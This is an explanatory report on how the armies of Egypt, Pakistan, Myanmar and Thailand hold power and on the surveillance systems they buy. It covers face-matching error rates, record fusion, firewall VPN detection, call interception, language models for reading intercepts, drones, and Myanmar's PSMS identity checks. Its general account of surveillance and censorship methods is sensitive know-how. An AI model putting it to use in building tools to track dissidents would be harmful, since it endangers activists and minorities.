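# Praetorian militaries in Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar and Thailand and their adoption of AI

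## What is a praetorian military, and how do these four armies hold power?

In Egypt, Pakistan, Myanmar and Thailand, the armed forces either govern or decide who may govern. Over the past decade or so, these states have bought street cameras, drones, and equipment that copies phone calls or filters internet traffic. The sellers describe a good deal of it as artificial intelligence (AI). One claim about these purchases is that they help soldiers stay in power longer. Another is that they make it easier for soldiers to take power. To judge either claim, readers need to know what kind of power each army already holds, because a general who is president wants different things from a surveillance system than a general who can bring down a prime minister without holding office.

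### What the word means

Political scientists call such armies praetorian, after the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who murdered several emperors and chose replacements. Most of the vocabulary for describing praetorian armies still comes from three works from the 1960s and 1970s.

Samuel Huntington's *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) traces coups to causes outside the military. In his account, coups become likely when more and more people make demands on a state whose parties, courts and parliaments are too weak to handle them. Without accepted rules for settling conflicts, each group acts directly with whatever means it has: "The wealthy bribe; students riot; workers strike; mobs demonstrate; and the military coup." Huntington also expected the army's politics to change with the society around it. Officers who face a landowning oligarchy tend to be radicals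 who break it up. Once the masses enter politics, officers tend to become conservative guardians who keep the newcomers out. Egypt's 1952 coup fits the radical pattern rather well, and Thailand's 2006 coup the conservative one.

Amos Perlmutter's *The Praetorian State and the Praetorian Army* (1969) divides praetorian armies into two types. An arbitrator army accepts the existing social order, has no political organisation of its own, and intends to return to barracks once it has found an acceptable government. It prefers to act as a pressure group behind the scenes. A ruler army has lost all faith in civilians, builds a party or an ideology, and has no plan to leave power. Eric Nordlinger's *Soldiers in Politics* (1977) classifies officers by how much power they take. Moderators veto civilians' decisions but leave them in office, guardians seize the government for a few years to restore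 order, and rulers take over the whole regime and try to remake the country.

A praetorian military uses its control of force to rule or to decide who rules. To describe the four countries, this section relies mainly on Perlmutter's distinction between ruler and arbitrator armies. A ruler army governs directly, while an arbitrator army leaves government to civilians but can veto their decisions or remove them.

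Every army has some political influence, but a praetorian army backs its influence with the threat of force. Generals in settled democracies argue over budgets, brief newspapers against ministers and often get their way without that threat. The difference is easiest to see when an elected leader tries to dismiss the top commander. Pakistan's prime minister Nawaz Sharif tried in October 1999, and the army deposed him the same day. Egypt's president Mohamed Morsi succeeded in August 2012, but the man he promoted overthrew him eleven months later.

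The older typologies are weaker on recent cases because they date from a time when a coup usually meant a junta, and juntas have since started holding elections. Elischer's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* describes two ways armies have kept control after coups since 1990: they rig the electoral process, and they amend the constitution so that the executive dominates everything else. All four of these armies now operate alongside an elected parliament of some kind, which makes it harder than it was in 1969 to tell ruling armies from arbitrating ones.

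### Egypt

On 23 July 1952, a group of mid-ranking officers called the Free Officers overthrew Egypt's King Farouk. Every president for the next sixty years came from the armed forces: Muhammad Naguib, Gamal Abdel Nasser, Anwar Sadat, and Hosni Mubarak, a former air force commander. Over that time, they pushed the army out of daily politics and relied more on the police and a ruling party, while officers acquired governorships, land and companies.

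The uprising of early 2011 reversed this. The army declined to save Mubarak, and when he resigned on 11 February, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces, a committee of senior commanders, took over the government. It supervised elections that the Muslim Brotherhood won, and the Brotherhood's candidate, Morsi, became president in June 2012. On 3 July 2013, after huge protests against Morsi, his defence minister, General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed him from office. Six weeks later, the security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in Cairo in a single day.

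Sisi, a former general, has been president since 2014, with official vote shares of about 97 per cent in 2014 and 2018 and about 90 per cent in 2023. Constitutional amendments in 2019 lengthened his term and allowed him to stay until 2030. They also gave the armed forces a constitutional role as arbitrator, with a duty to safeguard the constitution and the civilian character of the state. The Supreme Council must approve the choice of defence minister. Military courts try civilians, and army-owned firms build roads and sell food. Sisi has never formed a party, and Elischer's table of regimes that began in coups lists no army party for Egypt.

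Scholars disagree about whether Egypt under Sisi is still a military regime. Barbara Geddes, in *Paradigms and Sand Castles* (2003), distinguishes military regimes, in which a group of officers decides policy and appointments, from personal ones, in which one man decides and the officers serve at his pleasure. An officer can lead either kind. She put the Egypt of Nasser, Sadat and Mubarak in a mixed class with features of military, personal and single-party rule. The case for calling Sisi's rule personal rests mostly on how he has treated other generals. He replaced the chief of staff in 2017 and the defence minister in 2018, and when Sami Anan, a former chief of staff, announced in January 2018 that he would run for president, the army arrested him within days. But the armed forces have also gained money, legal privileges and constitutional standing under Sisi, which doesn't usually happen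 when a dictator has brought the army under his personal control. Sisi has probably become more powerful than his fellow officers but still governs through the army. If so, they are both his main support and the people best placed to remove him.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's army has governed directly for about 33 of the country's 79 years. General Ayub Khan took power in 1958 and handed it to General Yahya Khan in 1969. Yahya fell after losing East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, in 1971. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq ruled from 1977 until his death in a plane crash in 1988, and General Pervez Musharraf ruled from 1999 to 2008. Andreopoulos points out in *For Pakistan’s army, with greater power comes greater impunity* that the army pushed the civilian institutions aside in the coups of 1958, 1977 and 1999. Ayub banned the parties and jailed politicians, and Zia suspended the constitution and dissolved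 parliament.

Between these spells the army acted as arbitrator, often through Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), the main military-led intelligence service. Few Pakistanis doubt that the army helped the former cricketer Imran Khan into office in 2018. Khan and the army fell out in late 2021 over who should head the ISI, and he lost a vote of no confidence in April 2022 after the army withdrew its support. That November the outgoing army chief, General Qamar Javed Bajwa, admitted in a public speech that the army had meddled in politics unconstitutionally for decades. Asim Munir succeeded him. Khan's supporters attacked army buildings in May 2023, and Khan has been in prison since August 2023. Candidates loyal to him still won the largest bloc of seats in the February 2024 election, but his opponents formed the government, with Shehbaz Sharif, Nawaz's brother, as prime minister.

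Munir became a field marshal in May 2025, days after a four-day clash with India. He is the second in Pakistan's history, as the German broadcaster DW noted; the first was Ayub Khan. The legal changes followed in November. According to Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025), the cabinet approved the amendment on the 8th, the Senate received it on the 10th, the National Assembly ratified it on the 12th and the president signed it on the 13th.

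The Gazette of Pakistan's *Constitution (Twenty-seventh Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) deals with the military in one of its 56 sections, which rewrites Article 243, on the command of the armed forces. It abolishes the chairmanship of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, formerly the top post across the services. The army chief now automatically holds a new post, Chief of Defence Forces. The prime minister appoints the head of a new National Strategic Command, which handles the nuclear forces, but must choose an army officer and act on the army chief's recommendation.

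The rest of the section protects a person more than an office. A field marshal keeps his rank, privileges and uniform for life. Parliament can remove him only by the procedure for impeaching a president, which requires a two-thirds majority, whereas it can remove the prime minister by a simple majority. He also shares the president's immunity, and the same amendment extends the president's protection from criminal proceedings for life. Chatham House describes the two-thirds rule as a safeguard for the Chief of Defence Forces, but the gazetted wording attaches it to the five-star rank, so a successor who was an ordinary general would not have it. Munir is the only five-star officer today, so the distinction makes no difference yet, but it suggests that the drafters had him in mind.

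The amendment also makes these changes hard to undo. It creates a Federal Constitutional Court above the Supreme Court, whose first chief justice the president appoints on the prime minister's advice, and it forbids any court to question a constitutional amendment "on any ground whatsoever". Two senior Supreme Court judges resigned in protest. A day later, The Gazette of Pakistan's *Pakistan Army (Amendment) Act, 2025* (2025) restarted Munir's term from the date of his new appointment. Chatham House puts the end of that term in 2030, so he will be in command during the general election due in 2029. The act also bars the courts from reviewing the choice of the nuclear commander, whose three-year term the prime minister may renew on the army chief's recommendation.

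The amendment left the new chief's authority over the navy and the air force almost undefined. Parliament defined it nine months later in the Defence Forces Act, which the cabinet and both houses approved and the president signed in one day, 20 August 2026. Opposition members walked out after complaining that they had not received copies and asking for two or three days to read the bill. The law minister had told them to "learn to make use of technology", since the bill was on their tablets, according to The Express Tribune's *NA passes Defence Forces Act 2026, amendments to National Command Authority Act* (2026).

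The Gazette of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) gives the Chief of Defence Forces operational command of all three services and makes him the prime minister's principal military adviser. He may retire, discharge or retain anyone subject to military law, accept or refuse resignations, and relax age limits. The only exceptions are officers appointed under Article 243, in practice the heads of the navy and the air force. The Act and any rules or orders made under it override conflicting laws, and the Act applies retroactively from 13 November 2025. A companion measure, the National Assembly of Pakistan's *National Command Authority (Amendment) Act, 2026* (2026), gives the army chief the roles that the law on nuclear command had assigned to the chairman, whose post was abolished, and adds the new strategic commander to the nuclear authority.

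The government justified the Act on grounds of military efficiency. The statement of reasons in the National Assembly of Pakistan's *Defense Forces of Pakistan Act, 2026* (2026) presents the 2025 fighting with India as proof of what the services achieve when they work together, and credits "real-time situational awareness" and "network centric warfare capabilities". Many countries have joint commanders for such reasons, but efficiency explains less well why the joint commander should also head the largest service, or control the careers of nearly every officer in the other two. Admirals and air marshals below the top post who might oppose Munir now depend on him for their jobs. Munir still answers in law to the federal government, which appoints him and makes the rules under the Act, but a prime minister would need the votes of two-thirds of parliament to remove him.

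### Myanmar

Myanmar's army has held power, alone or with partners it chose, for most of the time since 2 March 1962, when General Ne Win overthrew an elected government and set up a one-party socialist state. A nationwide uprising brought down that system in 1988. The army killed thousands of people that year and retook power by force on 18 September under a new junta. The junta allowed an election in 1990, lost heavily to Aung San Suu Kyi's party, the National League for Democracy (NLD), and ignored the result.

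The generals then took almost two decades to write a constitution that would let them share office without risk. The 2008 text reserves a quarter of the seats in parliament for serving officers, who can block any amendment on their own because it needs more than three-quarters of the votes. The commander-in-chief also names the ministers of defence, home affairs and border affairs. Under this constitution, the army acted as an arbitrator from 2011 to 2021, with the NLD in government from 2016. After the NLD won again by a landslide in November 2020, the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, alleged fraud and took power on 1 February 2021. Mass protests followed, and then a civil war in which the army lost much of the country's borderlands.

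Elischer compiled his list of regimes that began in coups soon after Myanmar's 2021 coup, and thought it too early to say whether the junta would seek lasting executive power. The junta has since done so through an election held in stages in December 2025 and January 2026. The authorities had dissolved the NLD, fighting prevented voting in large areas, and the army's own Union Solidarity and Development Party won. Parliament then made Min Aung Hlaing president.

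Myanmar's constitution does not let a president hold another post, so Min Aung Hlaing had to give up command of the armed forces to become president. Ye Win Oo, a former head of military intelligence, became commander-in-chief in late March 2026. Generals have taken civilian office in Myanmar before, and this change affected how the army fights more than who governs. Reuters' *Myanmar military escalates civilian killings, monitor warns, amid diplomatic push* (2026) quotes ACLED, which records political violence, as saying that repression and bombing of civilians grew worse after the March reorganisation, with groups of two to five jets now regularly attacking a single target. It is uncertain whether Ye Win Oo will stay loyal. He now has legal command of the troops, so Min Aung Hlaing has to rely on him, much as the previous dictator, Than Shwe, relied on his own successor after 2011.

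### Thailand

Thai officers have carried out about a dozen successful coups since absolute monarchy ended in 1932. The two most recent targeted the political family of Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecoms billionaire who won elections with the votes of the rural north and north-east. The army overthrew Thaksin in September 2006 while he was abroad. In May 2014, under General Prayuth Chan-ocha, it removed what was left of his sister Yingluck's government, and this time it held power for five years.

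Before it allowed an election in 2019, Prayuth's junta did almost everything on Elischer's list. It formed a party, Palang Pracharath, and after the vote the electoral commission changed the formula for distributing party-list seats in that party's favour. A new constitution in 2017 strengthened institutions close to the military, and for its first five years 250 senators picked by the junta joined the elected house in choosing the prime minister. In 2023 the Senate kept Move Forward, a reformist party that had won the most seats, out of government. The Constitutional Court dissolved the party a year later.

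The army used to remove prime ministers by coup, but the courts have since removed two, one in August 2024 and Thaksin's daughter Paetongtarn on 29 August 2025. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Thailand* (2026) says the court removed her for an ethical breach over a leaked phone call in which she seemed to appease Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader, during a border dispute. In the call, she also described a Thai regional army commander as an opponent. Anutin Charnvirakul of the royalist Bhumjaithai Party replaced her in September and kept the premiership after his party came first in the general election of 8 February 2026. The army has no legal veto over his cabinet, but it largely controls its own promotions because a 2008 statute gives the decision on generals to a committee on which officers outnumber ministers. Two rounds of fighting with Cambodia in 2025 also brought the army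 back to the centre of national politics.

Thailand's army is closely tied to the monarchy. Successful coup leaders seek the king's endorsement, and officers justify intervention as defence of the throne. In 2019 King Vajiralongkorn took direct command of two Bangkok infantry regiments that earlier plotters had depended on. Duncan McCargo coined the phrase "network monarchy" in 2005 for the generals, judges and officials through whom the palace exerts influence. Paul Chambers and Napisa Waitoolkiat later described a "monarchised military", which draws its legitimacy from the crown and cannot easily act against it. On this view the Thai army is more the armed part of a larger arbitrator than an independent one. Studying this relationship is dangerous. In April 2025 the authorities detained Chambers on charges of insulting the monarchy over a seminar about the monarchy and the military, and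 he later left the country. Human Rights Watch counts at least 1,986 people prosecuted for speech or assembly since the 2014 coup, 284 of them for royal insult.

### From ruling to arbitrating

| Country | Type | Who governs, December 2026 | The army's main hold on power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | Ruler | Min Aung Hlaing, leader of the 2021 coup | Its own party, a quarter of parliament, three ministries |
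| Egypt | Ruler, perhaps now a personal regime | Sisi, leader of the 2013 coup | The presidency, military courts, army companies |
| Pakistan | Arbitrator, with growing powers of its own | A civilian coalition under Shehbaz Sharif | Command of all forces, a chief whom parliament can hardly remove |
| Thailand | Arbitrator, together with palace and courts | An elected civilian coalition | Royal backing, friendly courts, the memory of coups |

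Pakistan is the hardest of the four to classify. Elischer wrote a few years ago that civilian politicians there had reduced the army's influence, but that is no longer true. Chatham House sees the 2025 amendment as formalising a "hybrid" of civil and military government that began in 2018. The Citizen's *From military rule to military power* reported that Freedom House, an American organisation that grades political rights, still rated the country "Partly Free" in 2026 while noting the military's "enormous influence". The army remains an arbitrator for now, because civilians still run the economy, fill the cabinet and face elections, but it has written its commander's position into the constitution and so has less reason than before to stage a coup. Andreopoulos calls the new system already more durable and stable than the old dictatorships. It is too early to tell, because the arrangement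 is barely a year old and each of Pakistan's three periods of direct military rule lasted nine years or more.

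## How do the surveillance systems and drones these armies buy work?

Ruler armies and arbitrator armies buy from the same market, where products labeled AI use very different technologies. Face matching relies mostly on machine learning (software that derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them), while joining personal records, filtering internet traffic, copying phone calls and flying drones rely on it much less.

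### Telling use from possibility

Sellers advertise what a product can do, and a government's critics often repeat those claims as a description of what the government does. A function counts as a documented use only if a contract, a leaked file, an official statement or direct observation shows it. Other functions the product could perform count only as possible uses. For example, a contract for street cameras documents face matching if it lists face-matching licences, but not merely because the manufacturer also sells face matching.

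A submission by the advocacy group Human Rights Myanmar to a United Nations review does not consistently separate what AI could do with the military's databases from what it already does. Its table of the databases has a column headed "Potential AI functionality", where the entry for the hotel guest register is that AI learns a person's normal movements and flags deviations. Elsewhere the submission describes similar functions in the present tense. Some of them may well be in use. Myanmar's secrecy laws threaten employees and contractors who talk about these systems with prosecution, so a lack of evidence is only a weak sign that the functions don't exist. Still, it is safer to treat them as potential.

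### Matching faces against a watchlist

Governments often buy face matching as part of a Safe City, a package of networked street cameras, video analysis and a control room. The cameras send video to a server that stores and analyses it, and operators watch live video and alerts on a wall of screens. The analysis usually includes reading number plates, using machine learning to find and read the characters and then a simple lookup to check them against a list of wanted vehicles. Even without face matching, a Safe City is useful to an army because officers can replay the footage after a protest.

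Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, explains how the matching works in *Face Recognition* (2026). The software first finds a face in the picture and aligns it. A neural network then turns the face into a template, a list of numbers that is similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of two people. This is the machine learning step, and developers train the network for it on very large collections of labelled faces. The rest is mostly arithmetic. The software compares the new template with those on the watchlist, gives each pair a similarity score, and raises an alert if a score reaches a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold, and a higher one produces fewer false alerts but misses more wanted people.

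An investigator with a photograph of a protester can also search without a threshold. The software then returns a fixed number of the closest faces, perhaps eight, whether or not the protester is on file. If he isn't, all eight are wrong, and a person has to notice. People are poor at comparing strangers' faces, and Grother rates software as far better at it, especially when the people are tired, rushed or untrained. American police arrested Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey after searches led them to the wrong man.

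The software has improved a great deal. Grother tested it on two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two products from 2014 failed to match them, while products from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. A Safe City that still runs its original software may therefore perform much worse than the latest test results suggest. Blur, bad light and covered faces also cause misses, and very small, coarse images can produce high match scores for photos of different people, which is a worry with cameras on tall poles.

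### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a city's cameras scan 1,000,000 faces a day, and 20 of them belong to people on the watchlist. The system recognises 90 per cent of the wanted people. For everyone else it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 scans. That gives 18 true alerts and about 100 false ones:

correct share = (20 × 0.9) ÷ (20 × 0.9 + 999,980 × 0.0001) ≈ 18 ÷ 118 ≈ 15%

A system that correctly ignores 99.99 per cent of innocent passers-by is still wrong in about 85 per cent of its alerts, because innocent passers-by outnumber wanted people by 50,000 to one. Even if the cameras recognised all 20 wanted people, the share of correct alerts would rise only from about 15 per cent to about 17 per cent.

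Vendors' accuracy claims can hide this. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 per cent of people who were on file, at a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. At those rates the imaginary city would get 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be wrong. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it had cut its identification errors by more than 40 per cent since 2025 in a NIST test that searches visa photographs against border photographs. It published no absolute rates, including the false alarm rate needed to repeat this calculation.

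NIST's tests are harder than a street watchlist in one respect, though. The largest searches a list of 12 million people. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, another vendor's account, says the threshold in these tests allows false alarms on 0.3 per cent of searches. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) notes that for many products false alarms grow with the length of the list, since every extra name is another chance of an accidental resemblance. A list of 17,500 people is nearly 700 times shorter than NIST's largest. If false alarms shrink in proportion, the rate falls to about 1 in 230,000 searches, and the imaginary city gets about 4 false alerts a day and 18 true ones.

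That estimate is rough, because some products don't scale this way and mugshots are clearer than street video. But London's police get similar results with watchlists of about that length. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* reports 12 false alerts in a year from more than three million faces, or about 1 in 250,000.

Even at such a low rate, the share of correct alerts depends on how many wanted people walk past. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists eight deployments around Notting Hill on 30 and 31 August, which scanned about 293,000 faces and produced 221 alerts, one of them false. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the British civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes a railway police trial that scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert,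 which was false.

| Case | Faces scanned | True alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration, false alarm rate 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Illustration with NEC's 2024 test rates | 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Illustration, rate scaled to a short list | 1,000,000 | 18 | 4 | About 80% |
| Notting Hill, August 2026 | 293,000 | 220 | 1 | Over 99% |
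| London railway stations | 330,000 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

An army searching for its opponents could easily get worse results than the London police, who choose where to put their cameras and keep their watchlist short. If an army put a million people on its list, the same scaling would give about 250 false alerts per million scans. The software's accuracy also varies by population. Grother reports that one product, tested at a single fixed threshold, falsely matched pairs of young men at rates ranging from about 1 in 24,000 for some Eastern Europeans to about 1 in 1,600 for some South-East Asians. NIST warns that buyers often accept the vendor's recommended threshold, which the vendor may have calibrated on other populations. NIST's one-to-many comparison puts Myanmar and Pakistan in a South Asian group and has no group that covers Egypt or Thailand.

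It is less clear how much false alerts would trouble an army. In London a wrongful stop can end in court, and BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of ten false alerts in one year's figures concerned black people, which the police attributed to a small sample. A junta answers to no such court, so for it a false alert only takes up soldiers' time. A garrison that can spare the men for 118 stops a day may think it worthwhile to find 18 wanted people, even though the stops also harm innocent people.

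Checking an identity number avoids most of the problem. A soldier at a checkpoint types in or scans the number on a traveller's card, and the computer searches the watchlist for it. Only an exact match counts, so even a million travellers produce no accidental resemblances. Errors still come from typing mistakes, forged cards and names that should never have been on the list. To catch a borrowed card, the soldier can compare the traveller's face with the photograph on file, which is one comparison instead of thousands. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a mid-ranking product in that kind of test wrongly rejects about 1 per cent of genuine matches at a false match rate of one in a million. The number lookup needs no machine learning, but people have to pass a checkpoint and show a card, whereas a camera can scan them without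 their knowledge.

### Joining records

The identity number also makes data fusion possible. Suppose a state requires people to give the number when they buy a SIM card, check into a hotel or book a flight. An official can then search each database for that number and combine the results in one file. The file might show an address, two phone numbers, last Tuesday's hotel and next week's flight. The official can use the phone numbers to find call records, which contain other phone numbers, and then look up the owners of those numbers in the SIM register. Banks and airlines have done this kind of database work for decades.

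Machine learning is useful when records lack a shared ID number. Clerks spell names differently, and most Burmese have no family name, so many people share the same name. Matching software can compare names, birth dates and addresses to estimate how likely two entries are to belong to the same person. A false match adds one person's history to another's record. Combining databases also spreads existing errors, because a wrong watchlist entry now appears at every hotel desk and airport that checks the list.

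Software can then score the joined records, for example by ranking people according to their contacts with known suspects or by flagging unusual journeys. Human Rights Myanmar lists potential functions for AI that include mapping social networks from call data, predicting journeys from travel history, and linking a face on a street camera to phone and location records through PSMS, the system that checks travellers and guests against wanted lists. It also lists picking out conscripts from the national service database, though this hardly needs AI, because a query by age and sex would produce the list.

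Fusion therefore depends more on complete registers than on clever software. An army gains more from making every hotel report its guests the same evening than from using a better algorithm. Civilians often control the registers, so getting access to them is more a political problem than a technical one.

### Inspecting and blocking internet traffic

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each has a header with the addresses of the sender and recipient, and a payload with the content. An ordinary router needs only the header. Deep packet inspection equipment also reads the payload, as far as encryption allows, and works out which site or app the packet belongs to. It checks this against a set of rules and lets the traffic through, slows it, blocks it or records it. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* says that suppliers can deliver new functions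 as software updates, so the equipment may end up doing more than it did when the government bought it.

Most websites now use HTTPS, which encrypts the page. The browser usually still sends the site's name unencrypted at the start of the connection, so the equipment can detect which news site someone is visiting but not which article they are reading. It can therefore block the whole site, but blocking a single article is much harder.

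Outsiders know an unusual amount about one such product, a firewall made by Geedge Networks, because the company's internal files leaked in September 2025. Geedge is a Chinese company that supplies Pakistan and Myanmar. The leak contained more than 500 gigabytes of source code, work logs and internal messages, according to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) built a working copy of the firewall from the leaked code and identified the kinds of traffic it can parse and the format of its blocking rules.

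The core of the product seems old-fashioned. An index of the files by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, describes one manual on compiling rules for a pattern-matching engine and another in which engineers check tables of blocked addresses and apps to find out why a rule isn't working. Neither task involves machine learning. But a second Lantern page, which summarises a report by the research group InterSecLab on the leak, lists machine-learning traffic classifiers among the product's components, along with packet inspection and rules for each region.

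Classifiers matter mainly for detecting virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around blocks. A VPN encrypts everything, including the names of the sites, and sends it to a server elsewhere that fetches the pages. The firewall can't read this traffic, but it can often identify it as VPN traffic. The simplest method is to block the addresses of known VPN servers. Another is to look for patterns in the traffic. Many VPN programs open a connection with a typical exchange, and the sizes, timing and direction of the packets can also reveal VPN use. Engineers can write these patterns as rules or train a classifier on samples of VPN and ordinary traffic.

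If the shape of the traffic only raises a suspicion, the firewall can test the server by sending it packets and checking the reply, according to Cybersecurity News. A VPN server may reply in a way that no ordinary web server would, and the firewall then adds it to the blocklist. This probing probably also reduces false alarms. A classifier that misjudged one connection in 10,000 would disrupt a lot of banking and office traffic across a whole country. VPN developers respond by making their traffic and their servers' replies look like those of ordinary websites, so neither side keeps an advantage for long.

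### Copying calls and messages

Lawful interception works inside phone companies' networks and follows chosen people more closely than a firewall, which sorts everyone's traffic coarsely. Pakistan's armed forces and the ISI get access to phone networks through a system called LIMS. According to Amnesty International's *Pakistan*, a state agent has a phone number entered into LIMS, which then intercepts that customer's calls, texts and location. The location comes from the network's own records, because a phone company must know which mast is nearest to a phone to connect a call.

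Ordinary calls and texts are encrypted only on the radio link between phone and mast, so surveillance systems inside the network can capture their content. Amnesty International found that LIMS operators can see the content of web pages sent over unencrypted HTTP, but only which website the person visited if it uses HTTPS. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages between handsets, so interception in the network shows at most that a phone used the app, when, and how much data it sent. To read the messages, an intelligence service has to plant spyware on the handset or seize it and extract its contents.

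None of this copying involves machine learning. Software can then transcribe recorded speech or compare a voice with stored recordings. An interception contract doesn't show that the buyer has either function, and many services have employed people to listen instead.

### What language models add

Paying people to listen to intercepted calls is expensive, and keyword searches are crude. A search for "protest" finds a football fan protesting a referee's decision but misses organisers who have agreed to call their march a picnic. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can translate slang, summarise a month of messages, and answer questions such as who arranged transport to a meeting. They could let a small unit process material that once needed hundreds of readers.

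Language models can only read what the unit already has in readable form, which means texts, transcribed calls, public posts, group chats that an informer has joined, and the contents of seized phones. Human Rights Myanmar describes models that could pick out criticism of the regime in intercepted traffic even when the writers use coded language or sarcasm. This is a possible use, but it would work only on text that the firewall or the interception system can read. A language model can't decrypt a Signal message. False alarms are a problem here too, because real conspirators are rare among the millions of people who complain, and a model can also misreport what someone wrote.

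The better evidence on state security agencies' use of language models comes from outside these four countries. In March 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and texts. The aim was to let officers query it about the people they were watching. It was unclear whether the model had entered service.

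OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users were debugging and promoting a tool to search Western social media for calls to protest over human rights in China. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese security services. In October 2025 the company described another banned user, who had asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. OpenAI couldn't show that anyone had built the system. These cases make it likely that security services want such tools, but they are little evidence of how well the tools work.

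### Drones

Most small drones don't need machine learning to kill. In the simplest case, a pilot watches the drone's camera feed and steers by radio, then drops a grenade or flies the drone into the target. Conventional control software keeps the drone level. The pilot chooses the target, and jamming the radio link usually ends the attack. Some pilots now avoid jamming by steering through a thin optical cable that unwinds behind the drone.

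In waypoint flight, someone loads a series of coordinates and the autopilot follows them using satellite positioning and motion sensors, so the drone doesn't need constant steering. It can strike a fixed target such as a school or a barracks without a radio link, but it can't find a truck that has moved since the planner chose the coordinates. Jamming the satellite signals can send it off course. Larger military drones often fly this way while a crew on the ground operates the camera and picks the targets.

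Automatic target tracking may use machine learning. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and software follows it from frame to frame and keeps the camera or the drone itself pointed at it. Older trackers compare patches of the picture, while newer ones use neural networks trained on images of vehicles and people. The main advantage is that the drone can finish its attack after jamming has cut its link to the operator. The same kind of network could also choose the target without a human, but that is a separate function, and any claim that a drone has it needs separate evidence.

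A loitering munition waits over an area, then crashes into a target and explodes. The term describes how the weapon is used, not how intelligent it is. Israel's decades-old Harpy homes in on enemy radar signals without recognising images. Other models send video to an operator, who decides when to dive. Newspapers also apply the term to drones such as Iran's Shahed-136, which in its basic form flies straight to coordinates entered before launch and doesn't loiter.

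A strike on a moving vehicle is therefore poor evidence of AI, since a good pilot could have done it. Human Rights Myanmar thinks the military there is "likely seeking" semi-autonomous weapons, which is a forecast. Investigators can learn more from wreckage. A drone that recognises targets after losing its link to its operator needs recognition software and an onboard processor able to run a neural network, and the cheapest drones have neither. But a suitable processor would show only what the drone could do, unless the software or flight records also survived.

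## How does Myanmar's military find and arrest its opponents?

Myanmar's military catches many of its opponents by looking up their identity numbers. Police, soldiers and immigration officers do this with PSMS at road checkpoints, airports and hotels, and lately in people's homes. Outsiders know more about PSMS than about the military's other surveillance tools, because many travellers have watched an official use it. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes one of these travellers, a 32-year-old former medical student nicknamed Mee Mee. After the 2021 coup she gave up her studies to join the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), in which public employees and students refused to work or study under the junta. The authorities arrest CDM members for sedition or stop them from travelling.

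### From the registry to the arrest

On 2 May 2025, Mee Mee was on a bus from Yangon when the driver's assistant announced a checkpoint near Mawlamyine, the capital of Mon State. He told the passengers to put away their phones and collected their identity cards. At earlier checkpoints, officers had usually glanced at the cards and the passengers' faces. This time a policeman sat at a table and typed details from the cards into a tablet. Checking everyone would have taken too long, so he checked young people from regions where the resistance is strong, such as Rakhine and Magway. He found nobody he wanted, and the bus drove on.

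The tablets connect to a population database that the immigration ministry began compiling in 2022. Clerks first entered the old paper records, which the ministry said covered 52 million citizens, nearly the whole population. An immigration officer told Frontier Myanmar that the forms were full of errors and that staff "often had to guess what was written". Officials have also scanned the fingerprints, faces and irises of people over the age of ten. Since 2024 they have given those scanned a Unique Identification document (UID), a paper slip with a QR code and a ten-digit number. Frontier could establish only that at least millions of people had biometric records. Fulcrum's *Myanmar’s Digital Authoritarianism*, by the political scientist Su Mon Thazin Aung, repeats the regime's statement that it had digitised 52 million biometric records by late 2023, which is probably wrong because the 52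 million records came from paper.

Phones are linked to the same identity numbers. In March 2022 the military ordered every mobile customer to register again with their identity card number, name, address and a photograph of their face, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. Phone companies must give military intelligence their call logs and customers' live locations. Thousands of Rohingya, a largely stateless Muslim minority, lost their connections because they had no identity cards.

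Travellers who stay with friends also end up in the records, because households must register overnight guests and officials inspect homes at night. The exile broadcaster Democratic Voice of Burma (DVB) reported on 8 November 2026 that these inspections had become more frequent and stricter in Yangon. In the report, a resident of Thingangyun township describes soldiers, police, immigration officers and ward officials entering houses together. They photograph everyone inside, ask for identity cards and the household list, and compare these with data on a tablet.

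The officer's screen shows whether a person is on the watchlist. Kaung Naing Oo, a civil servant who had joined the Civil Disobedience Movement (CDM), tried to cross the border bridge at Tachileik one April. An immigration officer scanned his card, entered the number and showed him the result, "Black List". The officer didn't arrest him but wouldn't let him leave the country, according to Burma News International's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*.

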